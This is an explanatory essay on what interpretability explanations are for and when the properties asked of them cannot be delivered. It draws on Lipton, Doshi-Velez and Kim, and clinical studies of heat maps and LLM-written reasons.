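# What an Interpretability Explanation Is For, and When the Property Demanded of It Cannot Be Had

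## Two questions to ask before explaining a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to people. It overlaps heavily with explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), and many writers use the names interchangeably. Its explanations range from a one-line reason printed beside a prediction to a diagram of the calculations inside a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple, adjustable arithmetic. Doctors, lenders, regulators, scientists and the companies that build large language models want such explanations for quite different reasons.

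Interpretability research grew quickly in the 2010s without settling what "interpretable" meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that papers declared their methods interpretable without further explanation. Definitions are still changing: *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) proposes a new one for physicists, then discusses when interpretability is needed at all. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton named two questions that researchers routinely skip: what purpose does the explanation serve, and can current models provide what people are asking for? To answer either, it helps to know what these models learn.

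### What training rewards

Most of the models Lipton had in mind come from supervised learning, which means fitting a function from inputs to recorded target outputs so that its prediction error is small. Suppose a warehouse wants to sort returned goods automatically. For several thousand past items, staff have recorded whether the item was orange, whether it had black seams, and whether they put it in the "basketball" or "other" bin. A training program starts with an arbitrary function of the two facts, compares its output with the recorded bin, and adjusts the function to reduce the mismatches. Engineers then test the function on records they had held back, and put it to use if it picks the right bins there too.

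Now suppose that every orange item in the records was a basketball. The later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that a classifier labelling every orange object a basketball would then score well, even on held-out images. It would mislabel a plastic pumpkin if somebody returned one. Training never penalised the colour rule, because no record contained an orange item that belonged in the other bin.

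Large language models are first trained in much the same way. The input is a stretch of text, and the target is the next token (a word or part of one) in the original document. Training raises the probability the model assigns to that token. The text itself supplies the labels, and the function is much larger, but the objective is still a small prediction error on recorded data.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike a model trained only on passive records, a reinforcement learner acts, and the consequences feed back into its training. Lipton notes that it can therefore learn causal relations between its actions and what follows, though it may make mistakes in the real world while learning. The method still needs a score, and someone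 who cannot express fairness as a prediction error will have the same trouble expressing it as a reward.

### Why people want more than accuracy

The usual measures of a model use only its predictions and the correct answers, so anyone who has those measures and still asks for an explanation must want something they leave out. Lipton starts from this observation and argues that people ask for explanations when the training objective differs from what matters in using the model. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal. If anyone could write legality as a formula, engineers would add it to the objective and nobody would need to look inside the model.

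Lipton finds five aims in the literature, of which trust is the hardest to define. If trust means confidence that the model is accurate, test results provide it and an explanation adds nothing. But people may mean that they are willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people also err, handing over control makes the results no worse. A model that errs on cases people find easy needs a supervisor, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

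Another aim is to learn about causes. Researchers fit models to medical records in the hope of learning what makes people ill, although an unrecorded factor may cause both the illness and its supposed cause. Others worry about transfer to new settings, where a pattern that held in the training data can become harmful, as with a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. A further aim is to get useful information from a model beyond its bare output. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper and can't do much with an answer that only names a conference. The last aim is fairness. A court that uses predictions of reoffending needs some assurance that they are racially fair, and an accuracy figure offers very little.

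An explanation that serves one of these aims may be useless for another. For example, a diagnostic program that displays similar past patients can inform a doctor without revealing anything about how the program works or what causes the disease.

Lipton sorts the proposed remedies into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could step through its entire calculation in reasonable time. A weaker sense requires each part to have a plain meaning, and another requires only guarantees about the training procedure, such as a proof that it always arrives at a single solution. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and accounts for the model's outputs without changing the model. It might be a sentence, a heat map over an image, or a list of similar cases. The explanations people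 give of their own decisions are also post-hoc, since nobody can inspect the workings of their own brain.

Lipton illustrates a risk of post-hoc explanations with a system in which one model learned to play a game and another learned to put the first model's strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Because training rewarded the second model for sounding like those players, its explanations could be plausible without being faithful, that is, true to what the game-playing model computed.

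### Explanation as a patch for an incomplete problem

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar but more precise argument that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. If the designers of a clinical system for controlling cholesterol never considered whether patients would stick to the treatment, no error bar can account for that, because the problem statement leaves it out.

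They list several places where such holes appear. Safety testing is never finished, because nobody can enumerate every way a complex system might fail. Notions of discrimination are hard to encode fully. Scientists want knowledge but have no formula for it. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and predictive quality, may trade off in ways nobody has worked out in advance. By the same account, a problem needs no explanation if errors are harmless or if long use has already validated the system. For example, machines sort mail by postal code without giving explanations, and no one minds.

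Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation for checking whether an explanation has served its purpose. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, tests the explanation with its intended users on the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter checks whether they do better, ideally against a baseline of explanations written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might receive an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formula, such as the number of rules in a list. It is by far the cheapest, but it is useful only if earlier experiments have shown that the formula tracks how useful explanations are to people.

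That earlier work is often missing. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected more than 100 publications that present explanation as the way to satisfy some demand, and listed 29 such demands, from accountability to verification. Most of the publications asserted, without testing, that explanation satisfies the demand.

### From a purpose to a testable demand

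In his title, Lipton mocks a line he kept hearing from researchers, who justified their methods by saying that doctors would refuse an unexplained prediction. Few of these researchers had asked doctors what they wanted. His more fundamental complaint is that some demands may be beyond any technique. If critics want evidence that a lending model understands what a loan is, he argues, no method of interpretation can satisfy them when the model was trained by supervised learning.

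The first thing to settle is the purpose of the explanation, meaning the decision, judgement or action it is meant to support. "To understand the model" rarely qualifies. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates the proximate aim of explaining some aspect of a model from the ultimate aim behind it, which may have nothing to do with explanation. In one of Boge's examples, a conference poll asked attendees to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody could explain. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot might persuade patients, but the ultimate aim would be for them to consent to the safer operation and survive.

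An explanation's purpose then implies its desired properties, the conditions it must meet to serve that purpose. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a heart patient who receives a list of things to change with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The patient will act on the list, so every item on it needs to work. The scientist can weed out false leads, so omissions are a bigger problem. The same method could therefore serve one of them well and fail the other.

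Once someone has written the property down, whether an explanation can have it becomes a technical question. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) recommend first getting a specification from the user, then either building an explainer that meets it or arguing that none can exist, "for informational or computational reasons". Most of the informational arguments share one form, which the warehouse example illustrates.

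### Two models and two warehouses

Every item in the warehouse records either is orange with black seams and sits in the basketball bin, or has neither feature and sits in the other bin. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, Model A outputs the value of "orange" and Model B outputs the value of "seams". Both fit every record, and both will pass any test on held-out records of the same kind.

Suppose an explanation method receives only a model's predictions on the recorded items and is used to identify which fact the model depends on. It receives the same predictions for A and B, so it gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help, because each possible answer would then have the same probability for both models. This is an indistinguishability argument. If two situations give a method the same input but differ in the desired property,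 the method cannot report that property.

Testing the model on a pumpkin, which is orange and has no seams, easily shows whether it is A or B, because A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Someone who can read the model's formula can tell without the test.

The question can also be about the staff rather than the model. In one warehouse, the staff sort by seams. In another, they put anything orange in the basketball bin, and so far everything orange has had seams. The two sets of records match line by line, so the same training program, run with the same settings, produces the same model from both. This time the explanation method can use the records, the model's full internals, unlimited computing time and any number of imaginary pumpkins. It still cannot tell which rule the staff followed, because all of this material is identical for both warehouses. Somebody has to hand the staff a real pumpkin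 and watch where they put it. A prior assumption, such as that people usually sort balls by seams, could also settle the question, but then the explanation is only as good as that assumption.

Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), warns that the word "explanation" blurs the distinction between how a model works and how the world works. Probing the model can establish how it works, but not how the world works if the records are consistent with two different worlds.

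### Four possible findings

The staff's rule is an example of a *limit of supervised learning*, a property that no explanation method can supply because neither the training data nor the fitted function determines it. This is the most severe conclusion possible, and the only remedy is to add something from outside the data and the model, such as an experiment, further data or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

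The failure to tell model A from model B is milder. It is a *limit of a method family*, a proven failure of one class of explanation methods that other methods may escape. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe another such limit, which applies to LIME, a popular technique that explains a complicated model by fitting a simple linear one around a single case. They observe that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot match it everywhere. For example, the line that touches the curve y = x² at x = 1 is y = 2x − 1. It stays close to the curve near that point, but at x = 3 it gives 5 while the curve gives 9. No other line would match the whole curve either, but the argument doesn't apply to methods that can use something other than one line. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), there is also a proof of this general kind for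 popular feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to an output.

A *conflict between properties* is a proof that properties which can each be had alone cannot all be had together. Subhash and colleagues describe a frequent tension between faithfulness and brevity, and in a small enough case we can prove that the two conflict. Suppose the warehouse model flags an item for inspection when exactly one of the two facts holds, and the manager wants a faithful rule that mentions only one fact. The output depends on the seams for both orange and non-orange items, but in opposite directions. Any rule based on colour alone therefore gets two of the four possible items wrong, as does any rule based on seams alone, so a faithful rule has to mention both facts.

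Everything else is a *gap in current tools*, meaning that present methods fail but no argument shows that better ones must also fail. Failed experiments alone can never establish more than this, however many there are. The label is provisional, since somebody may later build a better tool or prove that none can work.

### When opacity is not to blame

Lipton offers a quick way to check whether a model fails because nobody can see inside it, as people tend to assume. The check is to look for the same defect in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the linear model has the defect too, opacity is not the cause.

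To apply this check to the warehouse, let the model's score be *a* × orange + *b* × seams. Every recorded item has both features, and should score 1, or has neither, and should score 0, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit without error. Weights of 1 and 0 give the colour rule, and 0 and 1 give the seam rule. A training program that penalises large weights will set both to one half, which matches neither rule. The whole model is two numbers, but reading them gives no clue to which rule the staff followed.

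Lipton gives similar examples. Linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones, do not necessarily reveal causal structure, and contain no human notion of fairness. Linear classifiers and decision trees can be as vulnerable as neural networks to inputs subtly altered to fool them, according to KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015). The American credit scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model partly for its interpretability, Lipton reports, but borrowers can still raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending exactly as before.

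The check works in only one direction. If a linear model lacks the defect, opacity may be the cause, but the two models will differ in many other ways. The linear model also has to be small, because one with thousands of weights may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight for flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

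### Whether anyone needs interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who complain of a black box usually want something further, such as justification or non-discrimination. She sees interpretation as one possible way to meet those aims, which people mistake for the aim itself. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out her alternatives. A user can be justified in relying on a system because it has proved reliable. An auditor can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. Someone who has to combine a system's output with their own judgement may need to know only which features it considered. Krishnan adds that describing what caused a network's output does not justify it. Pedeferri (2021),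 in a summary of her paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes the comparison to asking people for their reasons and hearing about their neurons.

Babic and colleagues make a similar argument. They imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can understand the rule, and understanding it destroys their trust in it. By contrast, patients reasonably trust paracetamol even though nobody fully knows how it works.

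Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply in *What is Interpretability?* that the existence of other solutions doesn't make it pointless to define interpretability. They are right, but this doesn't answer most of her argument. Buijsman's reply is stronger because it accepts her standard, good outcomes, and denies that reliable systems deliver them, since people make the decisions using the system's output. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time unaided and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in most disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with the more accurate assistant did worse than those with the less accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

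These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that attribution scores and similar aids have mostly made little difference, though explanations tailored to make checking easier have done better in a few studies. The reply is therefore incomplete on outcomes, and it seems to me to show a gap in current tools more than it refutes Krishnan.

To contest a decision, however, a person needs to know the reasoning behind it, because they may accept every fact in the file and still dispute that reasoning. Outcome statistics and reliability figures do not provide it. Buijsman's proposal still allows opaque systems, but only in supporting roles, where a human can give the reasons for the final decision without referring to the system's output.

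## A doctor who will not accept a prediction without a reason

Since Lipton mocked the claim that doctors would refuse an unexplained prediction, several groups have asked clinicians what they want. Some clinicians want reasons, but others are content with a system that is usually right.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined a program that monitors vital signs and warns of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. All ten wanted to know which clinical features lay behind a prediction, and they saw explanation largely as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They would tolerate an inaccurate model if they knew why it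 underperformed. They thought examples of similar past patients, a common kind of explanation in research, would help with a difficult diagnosis but not in an emergency. They would keep using a tool only if it kept being right about their own patients. This was a small convenience sample, and most of the ten already knew something about machine learning.

Clinicians in another interview study, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, discussed programs that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because staff already had too much to deal with. How much clinicians want an explanation probably depends on the task. A nurse interviewed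 for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for one when a program assigns a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be mistaken for another lung disease.

People may answer differently once they have seen a system. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff who had tried one, usually a prototype. Staff mostly used the explanations to check the output against their own judgement. They struggled to read charts from SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, and one participant described the "mental gymnastics" that reading one would take at three in the morning. Some worried that colleagues would rely on the system too much.

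Another weakness of interviews is that clinicians may not know what influences them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that some clinicians express scepticism about AI advice and then follow it. It also describes a radiology experiment in which the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on the AI, largely without their noticing. Interviews can show why doctors want an explanation, but testing whether it serves that purpose takes an experiment.

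### Accepting, overruling and justifying

Someone who says "The doctor just won't accept that" could want an explanation for any of three purposes. A hospital that has bought a system wants its staff to use it. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction needs to decide whether to overrule it. A patient may ask the doctor to justify the decision that follows.

To persuade a doctor to accept a prediction, an explanation has to be quick to read and fit what the doctor already believes about medicine. It doesn't have to be faithful, since an invented reason could persuade just as well. The explanation also may not be the main influence on the doctor's decision. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI guided whether they accepted its recommendations in 10 of the 11 studies that examined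 the question.

Getting doctors to accept an AI's predictions can still be worthwhile. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139. In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487. Copying the AI every time would have corrected 1,245 more errors and lost those 487 correct answers, so these doctors would have done better with more trust in the AI, whatever produced it.

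An explanation helps a doctor decide whether to overrule a prediction only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong and the doctor can spot the difference in the time available. Suppose a program is right for 80% of patients, and its explanations look the same whether it is right or wrong. After a doctor reads one, the chance that the prediction is right is still only 80%. This is another indistinguishability argument, with the doctor in place of the explanation method.

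Even a faithful explanation may not help a doctor tell a correct prediction from an incorrect one. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. For example, a model might correctly diagnose pneumonia from a fever and a cloudy X-ray. If another illness causes the same signs in the next patient and the model diagnoses pneumonia again, a faithful explanation will list the same two reasons, and they will look just as sensible.

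Patients need a different kind of explanation from doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling them in everyday words what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and keeping the algorithm's estimate separate from the clinician's recommendation. A patient who asks why she needs a biopsy mostly wants medical reasons for having one. The features that raised a model's score may not be medical reasons, especially if they are only correlated with the disease.

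An explanation that makes a doctor more likely to accept a program's predictions can also make the doctor less likely to overrule the wrong ones. Doctors should aim for what is usually called appropriate reliance, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. For example, suppose that among 100 patients there are 20 for whom the doctor's first diagnosis is wrong and the program's is right, and 10 for whom the reverse is true. For the other 70, following the program doesn't affect accuracy. A doctor who defers to the program in half of the cases in each group corrects 10 errors and makes 5 new ones. If an explanation that is equally persuasive whether the program is right or wrong raises that rate to 80%, the doctor corrects 16 errors and makes 8 new ones.

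The net gain has risen from 5 patients to 8, so the explanation will look like a success in a study that reports only average accuracy. But the doctor now resists only 2 of the program's 10 harmful errors, down from 5. In a group of patients where the 20 and the 10 are swapped, perhaps because the program is biased against them, the same explanation increases the net loss from 5 patients to 8.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

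*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased program. American regulatory guidance had recently called for explanations on the assumption that they would. The study surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states online between April 2022 and January 2023.

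The survey described nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, giving each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every case, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. The first two cases came without AI and set a baseline. Six more included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The last case included advice from a hypothetical colleague, The Hospitalist reports. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

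The biases were crude. One model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong.

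Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out some protection. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. The biased predictions did harm mainly by reducing specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that the patients didn't have.

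The heat maps failed to help in this experiment, but there is no sign that they did harm, since accuracy fell by more among clinicians who had no explanation. Later writers sometimes overstate the result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall among clinicians who saw heat maps while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive.

The explanations failed because clinicians had to infer from a coloured patch over a bone that the model had treated old age as pneumonia. They had to know what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place, and then discount a number that looked authoritative. Radiologists might have done this better than the clinicians in this sample, who were also younger than average and were answering a survey rather than treating patients.

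Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

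### When the reasons come in sentences

Language models, a newer technology than heat maps, can write a paragraph of reasons that any doctor can read. This removes one obstacle that Jabbour's participants faced, but when the reasons are wrong, their fluency may also make them more persuasive than a heat map.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI gave each participant ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, an early model that could describe pictures. The written explanations amplified the AI's effect on accuracy whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the written explanations,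 compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanations and 14.6 without them.

The same team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs without a list of choices. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, and the researchers concluded that expertise had made them resilient. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses for bad advice to change. Medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps. Still, the share of physicians who were right only where the AI was right rose when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The increase was largest, at 19 points, with written explanations.

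The most favourable recent result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

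Their own data give limited support for this. Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4's advice more accurate, with 80% of diagnoses correct against 75% for the plain version. A statistical adjustment for this difference still favoured the step-by-step format, but the researchers found no significant benefit from it when they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% or 31% of the time with the plain output, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first choice in at least 63% of cases. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, too few to show much about how doctors catch errors.

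Unlike a model's own reasoning, a citation gives a doctor a source to read. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers dermatology questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered questions alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

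Physicians who disagreed with the system were more likely to change their answer if they thought a source supported the system's. When the system was right and physicians had started with a wrong answer, 76.9% adopted the correction if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. When the system was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, 92% kept their answer if they saw no support for the system's (23 of 25 cases), compared with 34.8% if they thought a source supported it (8 of 23).

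Those physicians had good reason to trust answers that a source supported. When most raters judged that a source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Relying on that support misled the physicians in the minority of cases where the supported answer was wrong. The researchers did not assign support at random, so some physicians may also have rated the sources generously because the answer had already convinced them.

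*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates the two parts of reliance more directly. Adding written explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more encouraging study, in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, but the study's score combined agreement with correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice. As the example of the 100 patients shows, a combined score can improve even when clinicians get worse at rejecting incorrect advice.

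### Validation instead of explanation

One response is to give up on explaining individual predictions and test the system more thoroughly. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in 2019, pointing out that medicine already depends on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe a drug if trials show that it is safe and effective, and London would hold diagnostic software to a similar standard. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors called explanations of individual medical predictions a "false hope" and recommended rigorous validation instead. They argued that a heat map shows where a model found something important but not what it found there, so people assume whatever seems reasonable.

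Defenders of explanation reply that accuracy figures can hide a model's dependence on something absurd. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Its predictions might be accurate until the hospital changed its visiting arrangements. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes a similar case for heat maps in programs that predict from a photograph whether a patient's airway will be hard to manage. If the map highlights the background instead of the jaw and neck, developers can find the fault before the model reaches a patient. The standard accuracy measure would probably miss it. Testing at another hospital with different backgrounds might reveal that something was wrong, but the heat map would still help to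 find out what.

This is a good argument for giving explanations to developers and auditors, who have time to examine hundreds of cases. But a doctor with one patient and a few minutes may not benefit from the same explanations. London and Ghassemi's group could therefore be right about doctors even if their critics are right about developers and auditors.

A validation trial may show that a system is right about nine patients in ten, but the doctor wants to know whether it is right about this one. More detailed validation can partly answer this. Testers can report accuracy separately for older patients or rare diseases, and can check that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed asked for such certainty scores. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*,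 quote a healthcare specialist at a workshop who said doctors need to know a model's failure modes before they will feel comfortable vetoing it. The specialist doubted that doctors would always have time for the necessary training.

### Why the explanations failed

Some errors can't be revealed by any explanation of the model. If two patients have identical records but different diseases, the model must give both the same prediction, and any explanation of that prediction will also be the same. This is a limit of supervised learning. The doctor may still know something that isn't in the record, such as how the patient looks today. In that case, it may be most useful to show the doctor a plain list of what the model took into account.

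The biased models in Jabbour's experiment were different because their mistakes could be detected. The failure there is a gap in current tools, since no argument shows that a better display would also have failed. A sentence explaining that the model predicted pneumonia because the patient was over 80 might have worked where highlighting a bone in colour did not, if someone could generate that sentence faithfully.

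Limited human attention is part of the problem, but the limit doesn't seem fixed. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* notes that people often use mental shortcuts instead of analysing an explanation, and that interfaces which force them to think reduce over-reliance but are less pleasant to use. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Both remedies take time, which the emergency staff in the interviews said they didn't have. If an explanation takes longer to check than the diagnosis itself, clinicians probably won't read it.

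The more basic mistake was not specifying what an explanation was for. Developers offered the same heat map or paragraph both to make doctors trust a system and to make them suspicious of it when necessary, then often judged the explanation by average accuracy or reported trust. Neither measure shows whether doctors overrule the predictions they should. An experiment that tests this has to keep the advice the same while varying the explanation, include plenty of wrong advice, and report separately how often doctors reject the wrong advice.

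## A lending model asked to show that it understands a loan

Some people object to automated lending because they think a program that doesn't know what a loan is shouldn't decide who gets one. Lipton takes this objection seriously and claims that no explanation of a supervised learning model can resolve it. He gives no proof, but the argument is easy to reconstruct.

### One table, two subjects

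Suppose a bank has a table of past borrowers. Each row gives a person's income, their debt-to-income ratio and the size of their loan, and the last column holds a 1 if they defaulted and a 0 if they repaid. The bank uses a traditional supervised method to fit a model that turns the first three numbers into a probability of default. Such methods don't use the column headings, as *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) points out, so the bank would get the same model if it renamed the columns A, B, C and D.

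Suppose a factory keeps a table of its machines, with columns for each machine's output, its load relative to its capacity, the size of its current order, and whether it broke down within a year. If the numbers matched the bank's row by row, the bank and the factory would end up with the same model, just as the two warehouses did. Every weight, attribution score or diagram extracted from it would apply equally to machines and loans. The explanation "refused because of high debt" mentions debt only because somebody looked up the column heading and added the word. So no method that works only from the numbers and the model can show that the model is about loans, let alone that it knows what they are.

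Two real tables would never match this exactly, and real loan records contain patterns peculiar to loans. For example, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term, and a large enough model might reproduce that arithmetic. Someone could reasonably call this a partial understanding of loans. Someone else might say that a model understands lending if it can predict who will repay, in which case test results would be enough to decide the question. Lipton's argument depends on a stricter sense, in which understanding a loan means knowing what the numbers refer to and how they relate to things outside the table, such as jobs, contracts and recessions.

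A bank has a practical reason to want a model that understands loans. A loan officer who hears that an applicant's employer is about to close can revise her estimate, even if she has never dealt with such a case. The bank's model has no column for this news, so its output can't change in response. A linear model with three readable weights would fail in the same way, so opacity isn't the cause. The bank could add a column, but it would first need records of what happened to other borrowers whose employers closed.

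### What people's explanations draw on

Lipton thinks sceptics go too far when they reply, as they often do, that human decisions aren't interpretable either. Every speaker at the conference he was addressing could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California. To do so, they needed to know how conferences and travel work, but nothing about their own neurons. He adds that almost everyone who says people can't explain their actions still asks other people for reasons.

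A linear model is simple, but it can't explain what its predictions depend on in the world. A person often can, although nobody can write down the person's decision process as a short formula. Lipton concludes that researchers should stop arguing about the word "interpretable" and decide which of these properties they want. In the loan example, transparency is the wrong one to ask for, because the bank's three-weight model is already transparent and still can't show that it understands loans. The loan officer can show that she does, even though her brain is opaque.

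However, an explanation can show knowledge and still be untrue. In his earlier paper, Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain by another. He cites reports that university officials often attributed admissions decisions to virtues like leadership or originality, which they presumably understood, when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

### What changes with a language model

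The argument from the two tables doesn't apply to a language model, because the headings are part of its input. Its training text includes loan contracts, news stories about repossessions and arguments about who should get a mortgage, so it connects the word "loan" with many things that the bank's table leaves out. Yet its first stage of training also fits a function to recorded targets, so the lending model's obstacle was its narrow table. Lipton's claim is too broad if it covers every model trained to reduce prediction error.

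A lender who gives a loan application to a language model can get back a decision and a paragraph of sensible reasons. The paragraph is some evidence that the model has knowledge about loans. It leaves open whether the model used that knowledge on this application and whether the paragraph accurately describes what the model used.

A good definition is weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models still misjudged more than a quarter of the examples in a yes-or-no test where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked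 to produce or edit an example. These models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The experiment still shows why a lender should test a model on loan applications instead of asking it what a loan is.

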